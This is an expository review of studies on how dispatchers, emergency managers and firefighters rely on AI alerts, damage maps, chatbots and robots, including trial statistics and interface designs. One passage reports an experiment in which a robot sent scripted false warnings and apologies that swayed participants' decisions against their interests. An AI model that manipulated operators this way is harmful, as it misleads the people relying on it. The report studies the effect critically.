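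The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, most of which turned out to be false alarms. They compared recognition only in calls where the national cardiac arrest registry confirmed an arrest. After they excluded some of those, such as calls made after someone had begun compressions, 654 remained.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
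| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who did not see one recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

Across 169,049 calls, the model flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, partly because fewer than 1% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

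### Why a more sensitive model changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. Dispatchers did miss 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen, but judging by the trial's figures, non-compliance seems to be only part of the explanation.

Another part of the explanation is that the model seems to have flagged mostly arrests that a dispatcher would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of the flagged arrests in the trial when the software hid the alert. The two shares would have been roughly equal if the model's errors had been unrelated to the dispatchers'. The exclusions may account for some of the difference.

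The improvement from an alert depends on three quantities:

gain in recognition = share of arrests the dispatcher misses alone × share of those that the model flags × share of those alerts that change her mind

The trial covered only arrests that the model had flagged, so the second quantity was 1. Dispatchers missed 9.5% of these arrests without alerts, so perfect compliance would have raised recognition by 9.5 percentage points. The actual gain was 2.6 points, which would mean that alerts changed dispatchers' minds in about 27% of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. This estimate is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the counts, runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The alerts may have done nothing or may have prevented most of the misses. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of 10 points, which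 is more than perfect compliance could have produced.

Ignoring an alert may also have been more reasonable than it looks. Dispatchers already gave about 65% of the false alerts a full cardiac-arrest response, presumably because those patients sounded very ill. According to Blomberg and colleagues, acting on every alert would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more emergency ambulances, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest. An alert that contradicted the dispatcher was therefore right much less often than alerts in general. The extra ambulances would have increased emergency dispatches by only 2.7%, which a service might accept for the chance to resuscitate 54 more people. But an individual dispatcher would face many false alarms for each arrest she had missed.

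She also had little to help her judge an alert. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the Copenhagen tool did not explain its predictions, so she could not tell whether the model had picked up a phrase she had missed or misread one she had understood. Under the trial's instructions, heeding an alert meant sending a full response at once. A smaller first step would be to ask the caller again how the patient is breathing. By the rule for re-checking a "clear", a question that takes a few seconds is worth asking at a much lower chance that the alert is right than sending a doctor would require, provided the caller's second answer is better than the first.

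The trial could not detect harm from dispatchers taking the absence of an alert to mean that there was no cardiac arrest. The model misses 15% of arrests, and dispatchers who come to expect an alert for every arrest may be less vigilant when none appears. Blomberg and colleagues compared recognition only in calls that the model had flagged, so their comparison would not have shown worse recognition in other calls. Dispatchers also had good reason not to rely on the absence of an alert during the trial, because the software hid half of the alerts and server problems kept it from processing a quarter of all calls. They might become less vigilant in routine use, with reliable servers and no hidden alerts.

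### Choosing between waiting patients

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the one in Copenhagen and a later one in Sweden.

Two other studies in the review looked back at cardiac-arrest models that dispatch centres had already introduced. Byrsell and colleagues found that the model they studied identified 86% of arrests, typically after 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues examined the Danish model's errors. It often missed an arrest when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, had trouble with the language or said the patient was breathing normally. All of these can mislead a dispatcher too, which would help explain why the model and dispatchers miss many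 of the same calls. Lee and colleagues report how well the models in these studies recognised arrests, but not whether dispatchers recognised more of them with the models' help.

The Swedish trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), covered cases where one ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of these cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk and showed whether its confidence was high or low. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

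The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or if the patients' scores were equal. Across the trial's 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of those where they saw the software's advice and 62.5% of those where they did not. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers had planned for 1,500 cases but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

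Before the trial, Spangler and colleagues estimated that dispatchers would be right 65.3% of the time alone and the model 70.3%, a gain of 5 points if dispatchers accepted every recommendation. The actual improvement was slightly larger, at 5.8 points. Dispatchers and nurses may have been good at knowing when to overrule the model, or chance may have enlarged the difference.

The Swedish dispatchers requested the ranking when they had to choose between patients, and following it took no extra resources because the ambulance was going to one of them anyway. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation, and following it required a resource-intensive response that was usually unnecessary. These differences could well matter, but the two results are also compatible with a similar small benefit from both systems. A service could test whether advice works better when dispatchers ask for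 it by giving some of them automatic alerts and letting others request the same estimate.

### Damage maps after two hurricanes

After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings and roads are damaged. Drone teams at recent disasters have collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on site can examine. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe a model that labels the level of damage to each building in images from small drones (sUAS). They used it in Florida in 2024 after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and it processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

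The model had a macro F1 score of 0.554 in tests on four disasters that were not in its training data, compared with 0.175 for random labels. A perfect model would score 1. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for five damage levels, each of which combines the share of the model's labels at that level that are right with the share of buildings at that level that it correctly identifies. The researchers did not measure accuracy during the hurricanes, so it is unknown how many of the 415 labels were right.

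The 18 minutes also exclude most of the delay. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report that the images took about a day to reach them because of poor connections. The researchers checked every output by hand before passing it to emergency managers. The managers therefore relied on experts as well as the model, much as the commanders in Erftstadt relied on the researchers who compared the water levels.

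That check mattered at Dekle Beach, a coastal community that Hurricane Helene had hit. To send the images sooner, the field team had reduced their resolution to 25.3 centimetres of ground per pixel, far coarser than the images in the training data. The researchers considered the model's labels for these images invalid and did not distribute them. The full-resolution images arrived only after the drone teams had left. When the researchers ran the model again on those images, 82.6% of the labels changed.

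When the two runs label a building differently, at least one must be wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. Together, the runs therefore made at least 82.6 errors per 100 buildings. If the errors were split equally, each run mislabeled at least 41% of the buildings. If the full-resolution labels were mostly right, the withheld map's error rate was far higher than 41%.

The outlines used to locate buildings for the model were also misaligned with the images. Correcting the outlines by hand changed 39.1% of the labels. Some labels may have changed from right to wrong, so this figure does not establish the loss of performance of at least 39.1% that Manzini, Perali and Murphy report.

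An emergency manager who received the withheld map would have seen buildings coloured by damage level, as on any other map from the system. The researchers could reject it because they knew the resolution of the training images. Without the researchers, a manager would need another warning that the images used to make the map fell outside the tested conditions.

The researchers trained 91 managers and other practitioners from 57 agencies, covering the model's limits and the direction of its usual errors. The trainees showed little interest in the model's evaluation and asked only one question about it. Most questions were about fitting the output into existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

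This could be misplaced trust, but a more practical explanation is that people need to be able to open a file before its accuracy matters. During Hurricane Debby, the researchers sent map files that required special software, and the one mapping specialist available at the operations centre was soon overloaded. They later added tables and documents with street addresses. Practitioners may also have cared less about accuracy because they meant to check the damage themselves, as they did with road labels.

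### "Clear" roads and unmarked photographs

During the same hurricanes, the researchers used a second model to classify stretches of road as clear, partly affected or completely affected. It processed about three square miles in five minutes. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) talked to practitioners afterwards and report in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* that when the model marked damage, the practitioners immediately checked the image to see whether the road would really be a problem for their vehicles. They largely ignored the "clear" labels because there were so many.

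Checking a damage mark is a sensible way to rely on it if the check takes less time than a needless detour. Ignoring a "clear" label is harder to assess. A driver who ignores the label and keeps watching for fallen trees is not relying on it. But a planner who checks only the marked roads and sends vehicles down the others is treating every unmarked road as clear, even if he never looks at the label.

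The planner's approach of checking only the marks would be risky with this model, because it would reveal false alarms but not missed damage. The practitioners told the researchers that they minded missed damage much more than false alarms. On test images from other disasters, the model scored 0.912 out of 1 for clear roads, 0.263 for completely affected roads and 0.005 for partly affected ones. It almost never labelled a partly affected road correctly.

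Practitioners also accepted more errors if the labels arrived earlier, probably because a label is more useful when people know little else. Suppose a crew can choose between two equally fast roads, and the model labels one as blocked. If nobody has reported on either road, the crew should take the other one, even if the model is only somewhat better than guessing. Once a driver has been down the labeled road and reported back, the label adds nothing. The researchers conclude that the model was useful in the early stages, when information was scarce. They base this on what practitioners told them and did not compare routes or arrival times with and without the labels.

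In a search for a missing person, software can mark possible people in drone photographs, just as the road model marked damage. If searchers treat the marks as the practitioners did, they will look at the marked tiles and skip the rest. In the earlier example with 1,000 tiles, a searcher who spends 10 seconds on each tile needs almost three hours to check them all, but only about nine minutes to check the 55 or so that the detector marks in smoke. However, those 55 tiles contain only five of the ten people.

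If the detector fails to mark a photograph that shows a missing person, that person may stay missing and nobody learns of the error, whereas a driver will eventually reach a blocked road that the model missed and report it. The hurricane findings are therefore a reason to decide in advance who will look at the unmarked photographs, and in what order, instead of leaving it to each searcher's habits.

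### A language model as the emergency call taker

A chatbot can also lead an emergency response while a person follows its instructions. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 students and staff at an American university who had no first aid training. Each participant entered a cubicle where a mannequin was bleeding from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered aloud as the emergency call taker. Participants could not use any other help.

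Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, according to whether participants found the wound, covered it and kept firm pressure on it. Five of the 25 participants scored 3 or more, the level at which the researchers considered the bleeding under control. Their trust in ChatGPT averaged 18 on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with 18.6 for the other 20. The participant with the highest first aid score rated their trust at 14, and the one with the highest trust rating, 25, received the lowest possible first aid score.

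ChatGPT gave at least one command in 74% of its turns, while participants never gave it commands and rarely asked it questions. Its instructions varied between sessions. Almost all participants (96%) got the instruction to press on the wound, but only 72% got the instruction to keep pressing. About half got instructions to move the patient's body, which can cause harm in some cases. One participant answered "No" to ChatGPT's question about whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A trained dispatcher would have had to consider cardiac arrest, but ChatGPT went on to questions about the wound. The participant later said that ChatGPT had given good advice.

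Participants who succeeded and those who failed received largely the same instructions, so the high trust scores do not show that people failed because they relied too much on poor advice. Some may have understood that they should press on the wound but pressed too lightly or let go too early, and ChatGPT had no view of their hands. Grace and colleagues scored the outcome but did not compare each action with the instruction before it, so we cannot tell from their results whether the advice was bad or people carried out good advice badly.

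Grace and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's role as leader fostered trust. But ChatGPT led all 25 sessions, and nobody worked with a human call taker or without help, so the same trust might have appeared if ChatGPT had only answered questions. Participants may also have been grateful for any guidance in a frightening situation. One said that having nothing beside her would be worse. The experiment still shows that people who cannot judge the advice may trust it just as much when the response fails. Professional dispatchers and medics could compare the advice with what they already know, so their trust might depend more on its quality.

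### Agreement with experts and correct decisions

Lee and colleagues' review includes two studies of language models for dispatch. In one, GPT-4o Mini's assessments of simulated ambulance requests matched those of a panel of paramedics in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of the cases where the panel was unanimous. In the other, several language-model agents simulated conversations between dispatchers and callers, and physicians judged the system's advice appropriate in 91% of cases.

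Both studies had professionals judge the output. That is a sensible first test, but the results do not cover how a dispatcher decides what to do when a model's advice differs from her own view. Agreement was also higher in unanimous cases, which suggests that the model did best where a dispatcher would need it least. When paramedics disagree, matching the majority may not mean that the model is right.

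The studies differ in what they can say about reliance because they compared people's decisions with different things, or with nothing.

| Study | Who acted on the output | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Dispatchers | Against the cardiac arrest registry |
| Spangler and colleagues | Dispatchers and nurses | Against patients' later vital signs |
| Manzini and colleagues, buildings | Emergency managers | They did not score decisions |
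| Manzini and colleagues, roads | Disaster practitioners | From conversations afterwards |
| Grace and colleagues | Untrained callers | By scoring first aid, with a separate trust rating |
| GPT-4o Mini study | Nobody | By agreement with paramedics |

Only the two dispatch trials checked professionals' decisions, made with and without the AI function, against an independent answer. Neither trial's main result depends on what dispatchers said about trust.

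Advice to an incident commander is harder to score than a cardiac-arrest alert. If a commander follows a recommendation to withdraw a crew and the roof holds, the order may still have been right given what she knew. No registry records how many people would have been saved if the crew had stayed. Experts can say which order they would have given, but a study that uses their answers again measures only agreement.

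A fire service could avoid part of this problem by asking commanders about facts before asking for orders. In a simulated fire, the instructor knows which room the missing person is in and how much air each crew has left. An assistant could give commanders correct information in some scenarios and false information in others, and the service could count how often they accepted each. The service would then know whether commanders can recognise false information, which they need to do before they can reject a bad recommendation based on it.

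## What the interface can tell the operator about reliability

The Copenhagen dispatchers saw an alert with nothing to help them judge it, but an interface can also show how confident the software is or how it reached its answer. It can prompt an operator who seems to trust a function too much or too little, or automatically change a robot's level of autonomy. Each of these measures depends on an estimate or calculation by the software, which can be wrong. A measure can also raise trust without helping operators judge when to rely on the software.

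### When a confidence value is wrong

Many detectors give each detection a score. Developers can turn the score into a confidence value by checking on test images how often detections with that score were right. If 90% of the detections with a certain score were people, the interface shows 90%. The operator can then accept high-confidence detections and check low-confidence ones.

The conversion holds only for images that resemble the test images. Thick smoke or soot on the lens can produce a plain grey picture that looks much like an empty room, and a detector whose training images rarely included smoke may give "clear" a high score. The smoke then degrades the picture and also makes the confidence value misleading, just when the operator needs it. The researchers who withheld the damage map of Dekle Beach recognised the problem from the resolution of the images, not from the model's output.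 Software could similarly check brightness or smoke density without using the detector's score, but somebody would first have to find out at what levels the detector starts to fail.

Even a correct confidence value can be of little use for a "clear" result. In the earlier example of drone photographs, victims are so rare that the value would stay above 99% with or without smoke.

The value also leaves out what the operator knows. Given the neighbour's report that the tenant was home, there was still a 34% chance that somebody was in the back bedroom after the detector reported "clear" in smoke. A display that used the average for all tiles would show 99.5% confidence that the room was empty. It would help the commander more to see what share of people the detector finds in such smoke, because she could combine that with the neighbour's report.

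### Confidence labels and visible calculations

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence labels together with a display of the software's reasoning. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Rain and other route conditions could change these values. The software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, then learned whether they and the software had been right.

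For half of the missions, participants had a basic display that showed how much weight the software gave each criterion. For the other half, a fuller display also showed the scores the software had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. If the software had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's chart. Some correct recommendations contained a harmless error, so rejecting all advice with a visible mistake was not a reliable strategy.

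About half of the participants also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. The researchers told them that recommendations labeled "highly confident" were right 90% of the time and those labeled "somewhat confident" were right 60% of the time, and these rates were accurate. The last column of the table combines the other two, given that three in four recommendations were correct.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions right |
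|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Fuller, no label | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Basic, with label | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Fuller, with label | 91% | 73% | 87% |

With the fuller display, people relied on the software more accurately, but only because they accepted more of its correct advice. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and still followed more than a quarter of it even though the display contained the evidence against it. They also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the software slightly more, at 2.60 out of 5 compared with 2.41. For a fire crew, rejecting wrong advice could matter most, since following it may leave somebody behind.

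The confidence labels had no detectable overall effect on accuracy or trust. They changed how willing participants were to agree with the advice but didn't help them tell which recommendations were wrong. Participants rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the label read "somewhat confident" and 64% when it read "highly confident", but they also accepted less of the correct advice under the weaker label (87% compared with 91%).

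The labels could have helped more than they did. In practice missions without the software, participants chose correctly about 83% of the time. Someone with that accuracy could accept every "highly confident" recommendation and use her own judgement for the rest. She would be right 90% of the time on the half of missions with that label and 83% on the other half, or 86.5% overall. Participants did about as well with the fuller display and no labels. With the basic display and labels, they reached only 83%, partly because they overrode about one in nine of the correct "highly confident" recommendations.

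Other experiments have given mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe one by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the automation's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

These results are also close to a best case for the labels, because the researchers had made them accurate. In a burning building, a label that should read "somewhat confident" might read "highly confident". People who respond to labels as these students did would then reject less of the wrong advice.

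A warning about reliability may work better if it comes before the task. In another experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the software would be. A fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when they had been told to expect low reliability, but not when they had been told to expect high reliability, possibly because they then saw no need to study it. An officer who tells her crew before they go in that the detector does badly in smoke might therefore help them use the same display to catch its errors, though the participants in that experiment were not under the stress of a fire.

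### What a robot can usefully explain

The students could check the software's calculation because the map and the chart were on the same screen. A searcher can check an alarm in a similar way if the display outlines the warm patch that caused it, since she can see whether the patch looks like a person or a radiator. A "clear" has no patch to outline, so a more useful display might shade the parts of the room that the camera has not covered, such as the floor behind the bed. This would show the commander where a person could still be, but it wouldn't reveal someone the camera had covered and the detector had missed.

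Explanations can also increase reliance without giving people anything to check. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people searched for victims in an online game with a virtual robot, again called RescueBot. One version of the robot was silent except when it needed help. Another reported its actions and findings, and a third also gave reasons, such as a room being the closest one not yet searched. A fourth, adaptive version gave each reason only once and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

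In general, people trusted and understood RescueBot better when it communicated, and the researchers found no evidence that the messages increased workload. People also relied on it more when it gave reasons. The researchers measured reliance as the share of victims that a participant found first but RescueBot carried to safety. RescueBot asked for help with victims it could not identify or carry, so people who left a victim to it were mainly dividing the work. The experiment can't show whether reasons would have helped people notice when the robot was making mistakes.

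### Showing what could go wrong

In a later experiment, the same researchers used explanations that covered the possible results of a decision instead of the robot's reasoning. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, put 72 people, none of them recruited as firefighters, in charge of a virtual firefighting robot. The decisions included whether to put out a fire before evacuating a victim and whether to call firefighters into a dangerous building. The software estimated each decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. It left sensitive decisions to the participant and assigned the others to the robot, but the participant could always change who decided.

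The researchers had fitted the formulas for this estimate to ratings from a separate survey of 54 people. For sending firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim far from the fire, when the temperature is above the safety threshold, the formula is:

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

The result is 4.47 with 40 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left. Each participant worked with two robots with different levels of autonomy. One handed decisions with a result above 3.5 to the participant, so it would hand over both of these. The other handed over only those above 5.0, so it would decide by itself with 40 minutes left.

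Whenever the software assigned a decision, a third of the participants saw only the options and the sensitivity score. Another third also saw how much each factor, such as the number of victims, had contributed to the score. The rest saw possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written in advance.

Neither kind of explanation detectably changed people's trust in the robots' capacity to do the job. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions from the robots than the other groups did, although the overall association between the kind of explanation and whether people intervened was weak. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw the consequences took back decisions increasingly often once the sensitivity score rose above 4.1, but the other groups showed no such increase.

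Whether an operator was right to take back a decision depends on the standard. In the survey, people became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a sensitivity score of about 4.2. By that standard, people who saw the consequences intervened more appropriately. But the robot does not necessarily get sensitive decisions wrong. One participant explained an intervention by saying that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", which is a view about responsibility rather than the robot's competence. The share of victims rescued did not differ detectably between the groups, but most participants rescued everyone, so better decisions could do little to raise it.

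A list of possible consequences could also make people too cautious. A commander who reads that a crew might die may take over a decision that the software would have made correctly, then spend another minute reaching the same answer. To find out whether listing consequences improves reliance, researchers would have to compare how often people intervene when the robot is wrong with how often they intervene when it is right.

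### Choosing from a robot's suggestions

Firefighters who advised the same Delft research group said they most wanted autonomous navigation from a robot. They preferred to recognise victims themselves and to keep explicit control over where the robot went. The group built TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching) around that division of work.

The operator looks at the robot's camera picture and marks doors, victims and obstacles on its map. Software then gives every spot within the robot's range a score from 0 to 1, using 22 rules based on the firefighters' knowledge. A spot scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is near both a door and a victim, while a distant spot near an obstacle at the end of a cluttered path scores very low. The interface shows the three best destinations and, for comparison, the three worst, along with a chart of the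 factors behind their scores. The operator picks one of the best three, the robot drives there by itself, and the process starts again. Operators can hide parts of the explanation if they find it distracting.

Four people without relevant expertise compared TEAMS with joystick steering, using a small wheeled robot in two mazes built from moving boxes. Each maze had four rooms and six waste bins with sad faces, which represented victims. The participants sat with their backs to the maze, and the researchers blurred the camera picture to imitate smoke. Each attempt lasted up to 15 minutes.

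| Median of four people | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

Most of the four interviewees called the joystick more frustrating and demanding. One said their trust in the robot rose after seeing it go reliably to the chosen spot. Two said they hardly used the chart of factors, the most detailed part of the explanation.

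Another 26 laypeople who only watched recordings of the two interfaces preferred the joystick. They rated the operator's workload at 49.6 out of 100 with TEAMS and 38.6 with the joystick, and thought TEAMS was less usable and gave a poorer overview of the situation. Their trust in the two robots did not differ detectably.

An expert who had steered firefighting robots watched the same recordings and considered TEAMS an improvement. He liked having people identify the victims, because software struggles to do so when visibility is poor. But he wanted operators to be able to take full manual control, since three suggestions would not always be enough, and he warned against making the system too complicated.

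The researchers conclude that laypeople watching a video are poor judges of human-robot teamwork, which is plausible because steering looks easy when someone else is doing it. But the viewers may have noticed a real weakness in TEAMS. Mapping the same half of a maze took 5 minutes 16 seconds of video with TEAMS and 3 minutes 8 seconds with the joystick. The four people who used both systems also found fewer than half as many victims with TEAMS, although four people are too few to establish a general difference, and they might have become faster with practice.

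TEAMS made driving safer and more pleasant for these four people, but the comparison provides little evidence about calibration. The interface shows why a destination is attractive, but not how likely the robot is to get there or what it might miss on the way. An operator could therefore understand every factor on the chart and still not know when the robot's map had become unreliable. The researchers also did not score whether people were right to accept a suggestion.

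### Prompts to trust more or less

An interface could also compare the operator's trust with the robot's reliability and respond when they differ. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes a method in which software estimates the robot's chance of success and the chance that the operator expects. The robot then sends a message, which researchers call a trust calibration cue, to lower the operator's trust if she expects too much or raise it if she expects too little.

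Perkins and colleagues tested whether such messages can change people's decisions, using an online search-and-rescue game with ten rounds. A person and a robot searched different parts of a building for gold stars, which added 100 points each, and red circles, which subtracted 100 points each. After every round, the person decided whether to add the robot's finds to the team's score without knowing what they were. The robot's finds always gained points in one version of the game and always lost points in another. From the end of the third round onwards, some participants also received messages on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much they trusted the robot.

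The messages were misleading. When the robot was doing well, a message warned that it would not be able to identify targets accurately in the next round. The number of people who accepted its finds fell from 23 to 13, and those who refused missed out on 300 points. When the robot was doing badly, the message was an apology and a promise to do better. Acceptance rose from 10 people to 18, and those who accepted the robot's next finds lost 100 points.

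Perkins and colleagues conclude that cues can move trust in the intended direction however well or badly the robot performs, which is also the danger for a fire service. The messages in their game changed people's behaviour but made their reliance less accurate, because the messages were false. The effect disappeared after about two rounds, when people began to ignore the messages. Ignoring them was sensible in the game, but a crew that has learned to ignore false warnings may also ignore a true one. These results are preliminary, and the researchers report no statistical tests of the changes.

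A real system would need a good estimate of the robot's reliability, which is what the operator lacks. Suppose a detector finds 50% of people in smoke, the operator expects 60%, and the software's estimate is still 90% because developers tested the detector in clear air. The operator's expectation is slightly too high, but the software would register it as far too low and prompt her to trust the detector more.

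The interface would also have to infer what the operator expects, usually from her behaviour. A pilot who steers by hand may distrust the waypoint function, or her radio link may be too weak to use it. Perkins and colleagues note that frustration can also look like distrust, and suggest that a robot should then not try to change the operator's trust. They call this respecting trust but have not yet tested it. A safer prompt would describe the conditions, such as smoke covering most of the picture, and leave the conclusion to the operator. Such explanations may also be more useful than reassurance after a failure. Webb and colleagues found that giving a reason for a refusal can help trust recover.

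### Changing the level of autonomy automatically

A robot could act on the same estimates by changing how much it does on its own. Control is called mixed-initiative when either the robot or the operator can make such a change. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) examines this kind of control in a simulated search for a victim. It could leave a busy operator with one less judgement to make, but only if the robot switches for the right reason.

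EASIER, an Austrian project led by Graz University of Technology, dealt with semi-autonomous robots for emergency crews. According to DCNA, an Austrian network for disaster research, operators and robots can adapt the degree of autonomy as they work together. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for a mobile robot with an arm that would share control with its operator. The researchers wanted to find out how shared autonomy, interaction design and transparency relate to the operator's trust and mental load. They also planned to develop ways to measure trust and mental load continuously without disturbing the operator.

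A robot could use such measurements to set its own level of autonomy, but trust alone would be a poor basis for doing so. In the earlier example based on Guo and Yang's model, an experienced searcher's trust fell only to 0.69 after five wrong results in smoke, while a newcomer's fell to 0.43. If the robot handed back control whenever trust dropped below 0.6, it would do so for the newcomer but stay autonomous for the experienced searcher, who is more likely to over-rely on it. Yet its performance in the smoke was the same for both. Reliability in the current conditions should therefore determine the level of autonomy, while an estimate of trust could help decide how much to explain.

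The EASIER project ran two user studies. In November 2022, 39 people, mainly psychology and software engineering students, did a navigation task in which the explanations varied and users could take over some of the robot's functions. In November 2023, around 40 people worked with a simulated robot in an indoor disaster. That study compared explanations, ways of interacting and two interfaces (a virtual-reality headset and a control case with touchscreens and joysticks).

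The published results cover a narrower question than the plan. *Impact of Robot Related User Pre-experience on Cognitive Load* (Frering, Koenczoel and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with more experience of robots, video games or gamepads found it less mentally demanding to control a real robot in virtual reality. These users also rated the system as less trustworthy and were less satisfied with it. The researchers assume that experienced users expect more and judge new systems more critically. If so, a robot that reduced its autonomy for sceptical operators would leave more work to experienced people, whether or not their scepticism was justified.

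The project's publication list contains this paper, the plan and two papers on explaining robot failures and localisation. None of the four is about a test of whether adapting autonomy to trust makes reliance more accurate.

Operators would also have to notice when the robot switches. In the firefighting simulation by Verhagen and colleagues, one robot left 71% of decisions to people and the other left 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed the difference. They worked with the two robots in separate tasks, so a clear message at the moment of switching might be easier to notice. But a pilot who misses the message may leave the steering to the robot when she needs to do it herself.

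Even a switch of control that the pilot notices can come at a bad time. If the robot hands back control because smoke has made its sensors unreliable, the pilot gets the same poor picture. In the TEAMS comparison, people steering with a blurred camera crashed three times in a typical attempt. Handing over control helps only if the person does better than the robot in those conditions, and finding that out requires testing both in the same smoke.

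## How damage-scenario tests find the limits of a function

A damage scenario is a staged incident, such as a burning, flooded or collapsed building, in which testers measure how well a function works. They have to stage smoke, for example, to find out whether a robot or its pilot drives better in it, or how many people a detector misses there. The results hold only for the tested conditions, which are the range of smoke, heat, rubble, light and radio quality in which testers have measured the function.

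### One test from start to finish

Suppose a fire service wants to know how well a robot's detector finds people in smoky bedrooms. The testers could park the robot in a bedroom doorway and give the detector 20 seconds to scan the room. Searching the house would be too broad a task, because a failure could come from the driving, the radio or the detector.

They then overturn the furniture, fill the room with smoke and put a heated dummy behind the bed. In some runs they leave the room empty, because otherwise a detector that always reported a person would get a perfect score. They also measure the smoke, for example by recording how much light crosses the room. Without a measurement, another team can't reproduce the test, and an operator can't tell whether the smoke in front of her is within the tested range.

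Before the first run, the testers write down what counts as a failure, including unclear cases such as when the detector marks the dummy only after 25 seconds, or marks it and then loses it. If they decide these cases after seeing the results, they may be more lenient with a function they like.

In each run, testers should log the images, the detector's output, the smoke reading and the dummy's true position. They should also log what was on the operator's screen, what she did and how long she took. When the detector wrongly shows "clear", the search still succeeds if she looks again and finds the dummy, but fails if she moves on. The runs should be double-blind, like the dog handlers' exercises.

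### Damage to the site and damage to the system

Test scenarios can include damage to the site, such as fire, smoke, rubble and water, or damage to the system, such as a blocked camera, a lost radio link or a wrong map. Engineers call deliberately causing system damage "fault injection". The two kinds of damage often occur together at an incident, because smoke leaves soot on the lens and a collapsed wall weakens the signal. Testers should separate them, since the remedies differ. If the detector misses a dummy in smoke, they can wipe the lens and repeat the run. If the detector then finds the dummy, the crew needs a way to keep the lens clean; otherwise, the crew needs another sensor or has to search by hand.

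Testers can easily inject many faults, for example by sticking a film over the lens, switching the radio off for ten seconds or loading a map with a door missing. How the function responds matters more than whether it keeps working. A detector that reports "camera blocked" is temporarily useless but misleads nobody, whereas a commander may skip a room if the detector reports "clear" through a covered lens. A test report should count these two outcomes separately.

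Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues describe testing radio links with passive, active and virtualized interference. For example, a metal screen that weakens the signal would be passive, and a second transmitter on the same channel would be active. They also propose hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real equipment to a simulated environment so that testers can keep conditions the same in every run. On a real mission such as the one in Essen, the signal drops wherever the building blocks it, and nobody can repeat the run with a better link.

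### Test lanes, exercises and a nuclear plant

A test lane is a short course of fixed dimensions that isolates one ability, such as crossing ramps or reading a sign. Because the dimensions are the same everywhere, two fire services can compare robots tested at different sites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops such test methods for rescue robots, and the standards organisation ASTM publishes many of them. According to Surmann and colleagues, researchers and responders regularly check and revise NIST's methods under realistic conditions. They do some of this work at Disaster City, a training site of 210,000 square metres with full-size mock-ups of collapsed buildings and derailed trains.

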